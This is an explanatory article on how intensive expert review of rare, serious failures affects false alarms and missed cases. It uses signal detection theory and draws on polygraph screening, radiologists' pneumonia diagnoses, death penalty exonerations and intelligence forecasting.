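# How intensive expert review of rare, serious failures affects false alarms and missed cases

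## How false alarms and missed cases are counted

Intensive expert review means giving selected serious cases more reviewers, time, stages or accountability than ordinary cases get. Appeal courts do this with death sentences, hospitals with unexpected deaths, and AI companies with conversations that an automatic system has marked as dangerous. Institutions concentrate effort on these failures because they are rare and serious. People disagree about whether the extra effort makes expert judgement more accurate, less accurate or just more likely to raise an alarm, partly because they count errors differently.

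*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (Fienberg, 2002), a statement by the chair of a US National Academies committee, describes a hypothetical federal agency that screens 10,000 employees for spies with a polygraph, a device that records bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. Ten of the employees are spies. If the agency sets the test to catch 80% of spies, it finds eight and passes two, and about 1,600 people fail, virtually all of them innocent. If it sets the test so that only about 40 innocent people fail, it finds two spies and passes eight. The committee considered both results unacceptable. Although the test and the employees are the same, the second setting looks worse if only missed spies are counted and better if only false alarms are counted.

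### Outcomes, base rate and yield

A judgement about whether a case is a serious failure can turn out in four ways. With the agency's first setting, the numbers are roughly these:

| | Spy | Loyal employee |
|---|---|---|
| Fails the test | 8 correct detections | 1,600 false alarms |
| Passes the test | 2 missed cases | 8,400 correct clearances |

A false alarm is a harmless case that a reviewer judges to be a serious failure. A missed case is a real failure that a reviewer judges harmless or that nobody examines. A tally of the reviewer's mistakes leaves out the failures nobody examines, so it can undercount missed cases.

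Three rates follow from the table. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all cases that are serious failures, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. The detection rate ("recall" in machine learning) is the share of real failures that the reviewer identifies, here 80%. The yield ("precision" in machine learning) is the share of alarms that are real, here only eight in about 1,600, or 0.5%. Under the stricter setting, the detection rate drops to 20% and the yield rises to about 5%. People often confuse detection rate with yield, but a reviewer can catch nearly every real failure even when almost all of the alarms are false.

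Yield depends heavily on the base rate. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the full report behind Fienberg's statement, compares the 10,000 employees with 10,000 criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty. At the same accuracy and across the same range of settings, 83% to 98% of the suspects who fail are guilty, compared with 0.5% to 5% of the employees who fail. The council also calculated the number of false alarms per correct detection, which is about 1,000 times higher when 1 person in 1,000 is a serious risk than when 1 in 2 is. The base rate affected this number far more than the quality of the test or the strictness of the setting did.

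Base rates this low are also common in reviews of AI systems. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an initial estimate that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company compares detecting such cases to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

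### Discrimination and threshold

Signal detection theory helps distinguish what changed between the agency's two settings from what stayed the same.

Suppose a reviewer reduces each case to a single impression of how serious it looks. Most harmless cases look mild and a few look alarming, and a chart of how often each strength of impression occurs forms a bell curve. Real failures look worse on average, so they form a second bell curve further to the right. The two curves overlap because some harmless cases look bad and some real failures look innocuous. A reviewer with only this evidence cannot sort them all correctly, however careful they are.

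Discrimination is how well the reviewer tells real failures from harmless cases. It is usually measured by d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations, the common unit for the width of a bell curve. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the reviewer does no better than chance. The threshold is how much evidence the reviewer requires before raising an alarm. On the chart it is a vertical line, and every case to the right of it sets off an alarm. The part of the right-hand curve beyond the line is the detection rate, and the part of the left-hand curve beyond it is the false alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless cases that set off alarms. Moving the line to the left leaves the curves unchanged, but it catches more real failures and flags more harmless cases.

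The symbol for the threshold is c, the distance of the line from the midpoint between the two peaks. A positive c means a reviewer who demands more evidence, and a negative c means one who alarms easily. Anyone who knows the two rates can recover both quantities. Write z(r) for the point on a standard bell curve that has a share r of the curve below it. Then, if the two curves are equally wide:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

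c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

At the polygraph's lenient setting, 80% of spies and 16% of loyal employees fail, which gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.1. At the strict setting, 20% and 0.4% fail, so d′ is again about 1.8, but c is about 1.75. The d′ values match because the committee calculated both settings from one assumed level of accuracy. The example still shows why a change in missed cases alone is poor evidence of a change in skill.

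A d′ of 1.8 is near the top of the usual range for diagnostic tests. *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* (Scurich, John and Burns, 2022) reproduces a list of published values for many kinds of diagnostic judgement. Eyewitness identification of faces has a d′ of about 0.8, tornado forecasting 1.0, cervical cancer testing by experts 1.6, and the blood test for prostate cancer 2.0. Common tests mostly fall between 1 and 2, and values of 3 or more are rare. With the line exactly at the midpoint, a d′ of 1 produces rates of about 30% for both false alarms and missed cases, and a d′ of 2 about 15%. Reducing both to 1% would take a d′ above 4.5, far outside the range on the list. So experts normally make a substantial number of errors when they judge hard cases, and a reviewer can mostly only choose which kind to make.

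### Where the best threshold lies

The right place for the line depends on how common real failures are and on how much each kind of error costs. The reasoning takes three steps. Let x be the strength of the impression that a case makes, counted from the midpoint between the curves. With two equally wide bell curves, a real failure is e^(d′x) times as likely as a harmless case to make an impression of exactly that strength. Multiplying this by the odds before anyone looked at the case, p/(1 − p), where p is the base rate, gives the odds that this particular case is real. The reviewer should raise the alarm once those odds, times the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Solving for the x at which the two sides balance gives the best threshold:

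c = ln(β)/d′, where β = [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

*"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory* (Lynn and Barrett, 2014), a tutorial for psychologists, sets out the same rule. "Cost" here means the difference between getting a case right and getting it wrong, so the cost of a miss includes any benefit that detection would have brought.

In this example, a reviewer has a d′ of 2 and the base rate is 1%, so 100 of every 10,000 cases are real failures. If the two errors are equally bad, β is 99, its natural logarithm is about 4.6, and the best threshold is c = 2.3, far to the right of the midpoint. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, that exactly offsets the rarity of failures, so β is 1 and the best threshold is the midpoint. The table includes a case in between.

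| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best c | Real failures found (of 100) | Real failures missed | False alarms (of 9,900) | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 10 | 90 | 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 1.15 | 44 | 56 | 158 | 22% |
| 99 | 0 | 84 | 16 | 1,571 | 5% |

In the top row, the reviewer misses about 90% of real cases and raises alarms on 0.05% of harmless ones. In the bottom row, both error rates are about 16%, and about 95% of alarms are false. The reviewer's ability to tell real cases from harmless ones is the same in every row, with a d′ of 2. Only the weight given to a miss changes, and each row shows the best possible performance for that weight.

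This makes the percentage of correct judgements a misleading score. The reviewer in the top row is right 99% of the time, as is a reviewer who never raises an alarm, while the reviewer in the bottom row is right only 84% of the time. But if a miss does as much harm as 99 false alarms, the strict threshold would do nearly three times as much harm as the lenient one. Lynn and Barrett found the same conflict among 67 people who judged whether faces were angry in a game that awarded points and penalised misses heavily. Those who were more ready to see anger earned more points but gave fewer correct answers. A rise in false alarms after an institution decides that some failure is intolerable may therefore be a sensible response to the greater weight now given to misses. To show that judgement has declined, one would have to show that d′ fell.

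The formula also predicts that reviewers will miss a larger share of real failures when failures are rare. Reviewers do tend to do this, and psychologists call it the prevalence effect. It is less clear whether they adjust as well to the consequences of errors. Lynn and Barrett cite earlier experiments in which people adapted their threshold to base rates more easily than to payoffs. If that holds outside the laboratory, telling reviewers that the stakes are high may shift their threshold less than the stakes justify.

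The best threshold also depends on discrimination, because the formula divides by d′. A reviewer who discriminates poorly should rely more on the base rate, and on how bad each kind of error is, than one who discriminates well. If false alarms and missed cases are equally bad and the base rate is 1%, a reviewer with a d′ of 3 does best at c = 1.5 and finds about half of the real failures. A reviewer with a d′ of 1 does best at c = 4.6 and effectively never raises an alarm. An extreme threshold can therefore be a reasonable adjustment to weak evidence, and isn't necessarily a second fault on top of poor discrimination.

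All these figures assume two bell curves of equal width. The National Research Council, which made the same assumption, warned readers not to take its numbers literally but thought any plausible alternative would give numbers of the same order of magnitude. How bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case is a value judgement that statistics can't settle. The council distinguished "suspicious" thresholds, which catch most spies but also falsely accuse many people, from "friendly" ones, which accuse very few people. It gathered from meetings with federal agencies that they chose different thresholds, and that several, including the Department of Energy, had settled on fairly friendly ones.

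### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

If experts in a field all had about the same d′ and differed only in caution, an institution could fix its error rates by telling everyone where to put the line. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019) tested this idea using 4.66 million chest X-rays from emergency departments of the Veterans Health Administration, the US health system for former soldiers. The 3,199 radiologists who read the X-rays had to decide whether each patient had pneumonia.

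The economists needed to compare radiologists who saw similar patients. An X-ray usually goes to whichever radiologist is on call, so assignment within a given hospital and time slot is close to random. For each radiologist, they measured the share of patients diagnosed with pneumonia. They also measured the share of all patients who went home without a diagnosis and came back with pneumonia within 10 days, which they counted as missed cases. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile for diagnosis rate to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. The equivalent move between radiologists ranked by miss rate would raise the chance of a missed case from 0.2% to 1.8%.

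If radiologists differed only in threshold, those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases. Each extra diagnosis would remove one miss if the patient was sick and none if the patient was healthy, so one more diagnosis per 100 patients should reduce misses by between zero and one. The economists found that misses instead increased by 0.29. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases of it, which in the two-part scheme can only mean that they were worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

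Chan and colleagues measured skill and threshold separately by relying on random assignment, which gives every radiologist about the same share of sick patients. They estimated that share at 5.1% of patients at risk. Suppose a radiologist sees 1,000 at-risk patients, diagnoses 100 and misses 10 who are sick. About 51 were sick, so 41 of the diagnoses were correct and the other 59 were false alarms. The detection rate and false alarm rate can be calculated from these counts. On a chart of one rate against the other, each level of skill has its own curve, traced as the threshold varies, and the curves do not cross. The radiologist's position therefore lies on only one curve, which identifies their skill. The slope of the curve at that position shows how many extra false alarms the radiologist accepts to avoid one more miss, and therefore how heavily the radiologist weighs a miss against a false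 alarm.

The model treats illness as a matter of degree, so it measures skill by the correlation between a radiologist's impression and the patient's true condition instead of by d′. The average correlation was 0.85, ranging from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. The average radiologist treated a miss as 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm, ranging from 5.60 to 7.91 across the same percentiles. Because a miss is considered so much worse, radiologists who know their readings are unreliable have good reason to diagnose more patients. This explains how less skilled radiologists could end up with more of both errors.

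When the economists removed differences in skill from their simulation, variation in diagnosis rates fell by 39% and variation in misses fell by 78%. Removing differences in how radiologists weighed false alarms against missed cases cut variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and had no significant effect on misses. Requiring all radiologists to use the same diagnostic threshold made simulated outcomes slightly worse, while raising the skill of the weakest radiologists made them considerably better. The more skilled radiologists also spent longer on their reports. Time and effort may help radiologists tell who has the disease, but it could equally be that conscientious people are both slower and better.

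The separation of skill from threshold is imperfect. Patients were assigned to radiologists only approximately at random, although the central result was slightly stronger in the 44 hospital stations where radiologists' patients were best matched. The exact division between skill and threshold also depends on the assumed shape of the curves, though the finding that skill varies does not. The journal version, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), describes the two as only "partially identified" in standard settings.

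### What can produce a high error rate

The hospital records also make missed cases easier to detect than false alarms, a limitation that recurs in nearly every field where people study rare failures. A patient with a missed pneumonia gets sicker and returns, but a false alarm usually goes undetected because a healthy patient who takes antibiotics and stays well looks just like a sick one whom the antibiotics cured. The economists had to infer the false alarms from the estimated share of sick patients, because counting only known mistakes would have led them to conclude that radiologists miss cases but never raise false alarms.

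Uneven checking means finding more errors in one group of cases because people search that group harder. Two courts might each hand down 1,000 verdicts and get 100 of them wrong. Lawyers and journalists search the first court's verdicts for decades and find 80 of the errors. Hardly anyone rechecks the second court's verdicts, so only 20 of its errors come to light. The recorded error rates are 8% and 2%, although the courts are equally reliable. Intensive review creates this problem because cases that get extra scrutiny before a decision often get it afterwards too. The later checkers can also be wrong, for instance because of hindsight bias, which makes a decision look worse to people who know how it turned out.

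A different problem, the selection of hard cases, arises when the cases sent to review are more ambiguous than average. If a first screen removes everything obvious, the experts see only cases from the overlap between the two curves. Suppose a reviewer with a threshold at the midpoint has a d′ of 2 on everyday cases but only 1 on the cases sent for special review, because those are so alike. Both error rates rise from 16% to 31%, although the reviewer is no less able or careful. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, found such a pattern in face recognition. The stricter the software's setting, the less often people caught the false matches that still got through.

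Measured d′, which reflects how well reviewers distinguish failures from other cases, can fall because the cases are harder, even if the reviewers are no worse. Reviewers may also behave differently when the stakes are high. They may lower their threshold for calling a case a failure, which reduces misses but increases false alarms. They may also discriminate less well under pressure, or better with more time and help. A pure change of threshold is the easiest of these to recognise, provided that someone has counted both kinds of error. Distinguishing harder cases from worse judgement requires either judging the same cases with and without intensive review or assigning cases to intensive review almost at random. Both designs also need a way of establishing the truth that does not depend on which cases were reviewed intensively.

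## Four views of what intensive review does to accuracy

Some people think intensive review makes judgement worse, some think it makes it better, and some think it mainly changes which kind of error reviewers make. Others think the effect depends on how an institution runs the review. Much of the argument comes from death penalty law, where convicting an innocent person is a false alarm and letting a guilty one go is a missed case. The rest comes from research on intelligence agencies, where a false alarm is a warning about a threat that does not exist.

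### Serious cases produce more errors

Frank Carrington, a defender of capital punishment, wrote in 1978 that American courts examine death sentences so intensely that a prisoner is usually spared if there is the slightest doubt about guilt. Samuel Gross, a law professor at the University of Michigan, quotes this claim in *Lost Lives* (1998). He agrees that capital cases get extraordinary attention, but calls that attention a "two edged sword" at best and argues that it produces many more mistakes than courts would make if they treated capital murders as casually as ordinary robberies.

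He argues that the ordinary crimes that reach a verdict are mostly easy cases, because police who find no clear evidence after a burglary soon give up, and a prosecutor with a weak robbery case may drop it and try a stronger one. When a murder horrifies the public, police keep looking for a suspect and prosecutors go to trial on weaker evidence. As a result, they convict more murderers, but they also take on cases where it is hard to tell the guilty from the innocent.

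Suppose, for example, that prosecutors convict 100 people on strong evidence, and one of them is innocent. Under public pressure they then pursue weaker cases as well, and convict 50 more people, of whom five are innocent. They have caught 45 more guilty people, but wrongful convictions have risen from one to six, and from 1% to 4% of all convictions. The error rate has risen entirely because the prosecutors took on harder cases.

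Gross also thinks pressure distorts judgement within a case. Investigators may jump to conclusions, for example, and prosecutors find it harder to recognise an error after publicly committing to a charge. He separates causes of error that come with a notorious murder, whatever the punishment, from those that the demand for a death sentence creates. Abolishing the death penalty would make errors of the first kind less harmful but no rarer, and would prevent some of the second kind. The distinction applies to intensive review in general. Easing the pressure on reviewers would make them more accurate on the same cases if the pressure itself causes mistakes, but not if serious cases are simply harder.

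Capital trials can favour the defendant, because some defendants get better lawyers and some jurors hesitate to convict a person who might be executed. Gross denies that these protections cancel out the pressures to convict, because an error that benefits a guilty defendant does not help an innocent defendant who suffers from another. In signal detection terms, a threshold that varies unpredictably from case to case adds errors of both kinds and lowers measured d′, even if the average threshold stays the same.

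He concedes that uneven checking explains part of the record. Ten years later, in a passage quoted in *Capital Cases*, Gross and Barbara O'Brien still attributed the large number of death row exonerations to both more error and more detection.

### Scrutiny corrects errors

Justice John Marshall Harlan gave a classic argument for extra procedure in *Reid v. Covert* (1957). The US Supreme Court had to decide whether military courts could try the wives of American servicemen overseas, in peacetime, for crimes punishable by death. Harlan had voted to allow such trials a year earlier, but he changed his mind about capital cases, though he still thought military courts might be acceptable for lesser offences. He argued that a procedure good enough for someone who faces a fine or a prison sentence is not necessarily good enough for someone who faces execution.

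Harlan also argued that shipping every petty black marketeer home for a civilian trial would be far too expensive, but that capital cases were so few that the government could afford a full trial for each. Justice Felix Frankfurter, who reached the same result, noted that the Army had found only 13 civilians overseas to try for murder in seven years. He added that because death is irrevocable, courts should give procedural safeguards the most weight when a life is at stake. Together the two opinions explain why institutions concentrate effort on rare, serious cases, where a mistake does more harm and there are few enough cases to give each one special care.

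Neither justice tried to show that the extra procedure makes verdicts more accurate. Harlan was writing about the fair process a defendant is owed. But in *The Risks of Death* (1996), Gross quotes Harlan's principle and describes preventing the conviction and execution of innocent people as a central purpose of the special protections. He writes that most judges, lawyers and scholars had until recently believed the protections worked, and he thought that belief was becoming implausible.

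Justice Antonin Scalia argued in *Kansas v. Marsh* (2006) that capital defendants are unlikely to face an especially high risk of error, because their cases get such close scrutiny at every level. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a Kansas law that requires a death sentence when a jury finds the reasons for and against it equally strong. Scalia wrote that the system is vindicated when a court frees an innocent prisoner. He also quoted a calculation by Joshua Marquis, an Oregon prosecutor, who started from a count of 340 exonerations for all kinds of felony over 15 years and supposed that 4,000 prisoners were actually innocent. With 15 million felony convictions in that period, the error rate would be 0.027%. The calculation shows little about accuracy, because the 4,000 is a guess and the count of exonerations leaves out errors that nobody looked for.

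Justice David Souter, writing for the four dissenters, replied that false convictions are unusually common in homicide cases, probably because the cases are hard to investigate and the pressure to convict is intense. He and Scalia were partly talking about different stages of a case. Courts might make more errors than usual at murder trials, then correct so many on appeal that the final verdicts are more accurate than average. Gross allowed for this when he wrote that extra attention might catch some or even most of the mistakes it causes, although he doubted that courts were committed to finding them.

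Repeated checks can improve discrimination as well as move the threshold. The earlier reviewer, with a d′ of 2 and a threshold at the midpoint, catches 84% of real failures and raises alarms on 16% of harmless cases. Suppose a second reviewer is equally good and makes mistakes unrelated to the first's. If a case counts as a failure only if both flag it, the false alarm rate falls to 2.5% and the detection rate to 71%, which gives the pair a d′ of 2.5. If an alarm from either is enough, the pair catches 97% of failures and raises alarms on 29% of harmless cases, and d′ is again 2.5.

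The improvement from adding reviewers depends entirely on the assumption that their mistakes are unrelated. A new reviewer who reads the same misleading file and makes the same mistakes does not improve accuracy. Later reviewers can also correct only the decisions they see. American appeal courts examine convictions and almost never acquittals, so they can remove false alarms but cannot recover missed cases.

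### Blame moves the threshold

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, critics accused US intelligence agencies of failing to piece together evidence of the threat. When no weapons of mass destruction turned up after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, critics accused the agencies of reading too much into the evidence. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), the psychologists Tetlock and Mellers call this alternation "accountability ping-pong". They argue that it changes how readily agencies raise alarms without making them better at recognising threats.

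In their example, analysts must tell stable authoritarian regimes from unstable ones. Because the evidence for the two kinds overlaps, pressure on analysts can change which errors they make but cannot prevent errors. Forecaster A, criticized for false alarms, accepts many misses to avoid another false alarm, while Forecaster B, criticized for a miss, accepts many false alarms to avoid another miss. They are equally good at telling the regimes apart, which means they have the same d′, but they use different thresholds for raising an alarm.

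A whole agency can swing between these positions. After critics attack it for a miss, it lowers its threshold for warnings. False alarms then accumulate and damage its credibility, so it raises the threshold again, which makes another miss more likely. Tetlock and Mellers call this the "beta-shift cycle", after β, the symbol that also appears in the formula for the best threshold.

Tetlock and Mellers think the cycle also leads analysts who expect blame to put effort into defending themselves. These analysts justify past judgements, supply the answers that policymakers want and write forecasts that nobody can prove wrong. One invented but typical forecast is that North Korea will "quite likely" continue its threats, with the possibility of a sharp change in either direction, which would fit almost anything that happened. An agency that measured its accuracy openly could learn which methods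 work and improve its d′. Both forecasters would then catch more real threats with fewer false alarms while keeping their own priorities. Tetlock and Mellers offer this as a hypothesis, describe the accuracy curves they draw as "purely speculative" and say that nobody knows how much room for improvement there is.

Several habits of mind prolong the blame. People show hindsight bias and judge decisions by their results instead of the reasoning behind them. Partisans accept weaker evidence for conclusions they like than for those they dislike, and they suspect opponents of bad faith. Most people are also overconfident. Threat and time pressure make all these tendencies worse.

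### Scoring accuracy separately from values

Tetlock and Mellers propose a remedy in three steps. First, politicians from both parties agree in closed meetings that blame after the event is a poor way to evaluate forecasts. Next, analysts give numerical probabilities for well-defined events, and the agency scores them over many forecasts. Finally, the agency invites its critics to compete under the same rules.

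The scoring is meant to separate how likely a threat is from how bad it would be to miss it, which warnings usually mix together. One common method squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose an analyst believes that an attack has a 10% chance but reports 40% so that ministers will pay attention. If the analyst's belief is right, an honest forecast gets an average score of 0.09 and the inflated one gets 0.18. Playing down the threat would also worsen the average score.

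Politicians can then decide how much a miss matters. If they think a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, they should act whenever the probability exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%, so the honest forecast of 10% is enough to justify acting. Tetlock and Mellers mention the view attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney that even a 1% chance of missing Iraqi weapons was intolerable. Acting on a 1% chance means treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Under Tetlock and Mellers's scheme, a politician who believes this can defend it in public but cannot press analysts to report a higher number.

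Agencies could also show politicians scores that give extra weight to whichever error they most want to avoid. Rewarding analysts on those scores would bring the old problem back. If the penalty were ten times larger when the event happens, an analyst who believes the chance is 10% would get the best average score by reporting 53%. Tetlock and Mellers therefore want analysts rewarded on the neutral score and the weighted scores used only for policy choices.

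They recommend adversarial collaboration for the critics, a method the psychologist Daniel Kahneman developed for scientific disputes. Opponents agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. For instance, people who think China's intentions are defensive might agree to reduce their confidence from 90% to 75% if its navy claims islands more aggressively than they expected.

Tetlock and Mellers raise many of the plan's obvious difficulties. No politician wants to admit to tolerating any risk of a radiological bomb in an American city, although zero tolerance would mean accepting unlimited false alarms. An agency that publishes its scores may reveal that prediction markets do better. Scores can also mislead when failures are rare, because an analyst who always forecasts a probability near zero will score well for years without being able to recognise a threat. Tetlock and Mellers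 would therefore check whether analysts give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not, and whether events forecast at 80% happen about 80% of the time. Either check takes a long time with only a few real failures to learn from.

Britain's experience over Iraq gives some support to the idea that past errors move thresholds. A committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reviewed the work of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepares assessments for ministers. The UK Government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005) quotes and accepts its finding that an "over-reaction to previous errors" had influenced assessments, creating a risk that worst-case estimates would become accepted wisdom. Butler explained that the errors were underestimates in a statement that appears in the Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements,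 the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'* (2004). *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, part of the later Iraq Inquiry's report, quotes a more direct passage, which says that where the evidence could support either inference, analysts tended to infer that banned weapons programmes existed, and that they used "a different burden of proof".

That describes a lower threshold almost exactly, but Butler's committee also found that analysts had considered alternative explanations less fully and that some sources were unreliable. Both faults would reduce discrimination. The committee judged the assessments after the invasion had failed to uncover the expected weapons, so the errors may have looked more obvious than they were. The British government responded that assessments would normally present the most likely case and clearly label any worst case. Like the scoring scheme, this keeps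 analysts' fear of a miss from inflating their estimates.

### Results depend on procedure

Tetlock and Mellers think some forms of accountability do not have the effects of ping-pong. Their chapter *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (2011) defines accountability by who must answer to whom, for what, under which rules and with what consequences. They cite experiments in which accountable people gave better calibrated probabilities and took contrary evidence more seriously, and others in which they became more defensive or let irrelevant clues distract them. They therefore consider whether accountability works too broad a question.

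One reason for the difference is what reviewers know about their audience. An analyst who knows what a superior believes can just agree, while one who doesn't has more reason to look for weaknesses in the argument. The superior's tolerance of dissent may also matter. Such details can change what analysts say they think, and sometimes how they think.

Institutions also choose whether to judge people by their methods or their results, and Tetlock and Mellers find problems with both. Analysts judged by results may copy one another for safety, or choose easy forecasts to improve their scores. Tetlock and Mellers compare these analysts to managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who received bonuses only when earnings rose and so shifted the timing of shipments to produce steady growth. Analysts judged by methods may put their effort into looking rigorous. Tetlock and Mellers suggest that a mixture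 may work better, with the balance depending on the task. Results alone are a particularly poor guide for rare failures, since one lucky or unlucky call can dominate a reviewer's record.

Accuracy also depends on who reviews the cases, as the large differences in skill among Chan and colleagues' radiologists showed, and on which other cases are in the batch. With a base rate of 1% and both errors equally bad, the reviewer with a d′ of 2 did best by finding only 10% of real failures. In a batch where half the cases are real, the best threshold would let the same reviewer find 84%. An institution could therefore change the detection rate a great deal by sending reviewers a different mix of cases, even if their skill, instructions and time stayed the same. How far experts actually adjust their thresholds to the mix is an empirical question.

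The weakness of this position is that "it depends" can fit any result. To test it, someone has to say in advance which procedure should reduce which error. Tetlock and Mellers recommend controlled field trials, introduced in phases, so agencies can learn whether a reform does more good than harm before relying on it.

### Predictions and points of disagreement

The table sets out what intensive review should do, compared with ordinary review, if each view is right.

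| View | False alarms | Missed cases | Discrimination | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious cases produce more errors | More | Fewer, because institutions pursue weak cases | Lower, from harder cases and pressure | Lower |
| Scrutiny corrects errors | Fewer | Fewer only if reviewers also recheck cleared cases | Higher | Higher |
| Blame moves the threshold: after a miss | More | Fewer | Unchanged | Lower |
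| Blame moves the threshold: after a false alarm | Fewer | More | Unchanged | Higher |
| Results depend on procedure | Fewer with independent reviewers; more if they fear blame for a miss | Fewer with independent reviewers; more if failures are scarce in the batch | Higher or lower, depending on the design | Depends on the design and the base rate |

The arguments of Gross and of Tetlock and Mellers imply the same results after a publicised miss in every column except discrimination. A rise in false alarms therefore does not help to choose between them.

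The most basic disagreement is over whether serious cases are harder. Gross's argument about weak evidence depends on their being harder, but it could be right even if pressure does not reduce accuracy.

It is also unclear how large the prevalence effect is among experts. If it is large, reviewers may catch a larger share of the failures in a selected batch because failures are more common there, and the institution may wrongly credit the extra care. The improvement would then disappear when the same reviewers returned to ordinary work.

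Defenders of layered review expect later reviewers to be better informed than the original decision-makers. New evidence about what happened is clearly useful, but it often comes with knowledge of the outcome. The larger the resulting hindsight bias, the more often the errors later reviewers find in their colleagues' decisions will be false alarms.

If Tetlock and Mellers are right, thresholds should move after failures. After a publicised miss, alarms should increase and misses should decrease, while d′ stays roughly constant. The reverse should follow a publicised false alarm. If alarms rise without a fall in misses, a change of threshold cannot be the whole explanation.

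People also disagree about whether adding reviewers helps. The calculation for two reviewers shows a clear advantage when their mistakes are unrelated, but colleagues who share training, files and a fear of the same bad publicity may make many of the same mistakes. Having them judge cases separately before they confer would show how often they make the same errors.

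## Are death penalty cases judged worse, or only checked more closely?

Death sentences make up less than 0.1% of prison sentences in the United States, but they accounted for about 12% of known exonerations from 1989 to early 2012. *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014) puts the disproportion at more than 130 to 1. An exoneration officially clears a convicted person because of new evidence of innocence, through an act such as a pardon, an acquittal or a dismissal of charges. Courts may convict innocent people more often when a death sentence is possible, or more of their mistakes may be found because these cases are checked more closely.

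### Why capital cases might go wrong more often

Most murders are easy to solve, because the killer is usually a relative, friend or acquaintance of the victim. In *Lost Lives*, which reuses much of his 1996 article, Gross points out that death sentences come disproportionately from murders that are hard to solve. In Georgia, Florida and Illinois between 1976 and 1980, strangers killed 17% to 22% of homicide victims, but those killings led to 55% to 71% of the death sentences.

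In Chicago in the early 1980s, police solved 13% of reported robberies within two months, but 57% of robberies in which the robber killed someone. Police probably had worse evidence in the killings, since the main witness was dead, so Gross attributes the difference to greater police effort.

Without a living victim to identify the attacker, police rely more on accomplices, jail informants and confessions. A real killer who fears execution has a strong reason to blame someone else, and prosecutors can offer an informant more in a big case. Police also reserve long interrogations mostly for murders. Missouri police questioned Melvin Reynolds, a man of limited intelligence, for 14 hours about the killing of a four-year-old boy, until he told them, "I'll say so if you want me to." He spent four years in prison before another man confessed.

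*Frequency and Predictors of False Conviction* (Gross and O'Brien, 2008) gives figures that fit this account. Among US exonerations from 1989 to 2003, reported perjury played a part in 56% of the murder cases and 25% of the rape cases, and false confessions in 20% and 7%. These figures show that wrongful murder convictions have different causes from wrongful rape convictions, but not that they are more common. Gross and O'Brien also warn against treating a cause found afterwards as a warning sign. Nearly 90% of the rape exonerations involved a mistaken eyewitness, but the victim also identifies the defendant in most correct rape convictions.

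Public pressure can make weak evidence worse. In 1983, someone abducted, raped and murdered ten-year-old Jeanine Nicarico in Naperville, Illinois. The investigation failed publicly for 13 months. Then, less than two weeks before the local prosecutor faced re-election, the authorities charged three men, two of whom received death sentences. The case collapsed more than 12 years after the murder, when a police officer admitted lying under oath at one defendant's third trial. Gross argues that if the crime had been a jewellery theft, there would probably have been no arrests and so no wrongful convictions.

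At the time Gross wrote, prosecutors lost about 30% of murder trials and 15% of other felony trials. This fits his claim that they take weaker cases to court when the charge is murder, although better defence lawyers or more cautious jurors would produce the same pattern.

Two further causes come from the death penalty itself. Courts exclude most people who strongly oppose capital punishment from capital juries, and Gross cites many experiments and surveys suggesting that the remaining jurors convict more readily. In signal detection terms, this lowers the threshold for conviction. Fear of execution also leads some innocent people to plead guilty. Gross cites 16 innocent homicide defendants who did so, most explicitly to avoid execution, but he could find only one reported case of an innocent defendant pleading guilty to any other crime.

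### How much closer checking could explain

About 95% of felony convictions in the United States follow a guilty plea, usually after a bargain and with no evidence presented. Most convicted people never have a lawyer again. Capital defendants nearly always have a jury trial, keep a lawyer for as long as they are on death row, and have their cases reviewed repeatedly. Because death row cases are checked so much more closely, they could account for most known errors even if courts made mistakes equally often in all kinds of cases.

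The number of wrongful convictions discovered depends strongly on the means of checking them. For example, strangers commit several times as many robberies as rapes, and robbery victims often get a worse look at the criminal, so Gross and O'Brien expect far more wrongful convictions for robbery. Yet almost nobody convicted of robbery is exonerated. Rapists often leave DNA that can prove a convicted man innocent years later, and robbers seldom do.

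Gross doubts that closer checking fully explains why capital cases make up a disproportionate share of known errors. Many of these errors, in capital and ordinary cases alike, were discovered by chance, and chance discoveries should be no more likely in capital cases. If even a third of the errors were found by chance alone, he argues, such a large disproportion would be surprising unless capital cases really did go wrong more often.

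Luck depends on attention, which weakens this argument. Gross himself writes that publicity creates opportunities for lucky breaks and that long appeals give the real killer time to confess. His example is Randall Dale Adams, whom Texas had sentenced to death. The film-maker Errol Morris met Adams by chance and made a documentary that led to his release. But Morris was researching psychiatric testimony in capital trials, so he was unlikely to meet someone wrongly convicted of burglary.

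Gross and O'Brien find it hard to believe that better review alone explains why people sentenced to death are exonerated at a higher rate than other prisoners. If other prisoners had been exonerated at the same rate, there would have been about 87,000 exonerations outside death row from 1989 to 2003, instead of the 266 that researchers counted.

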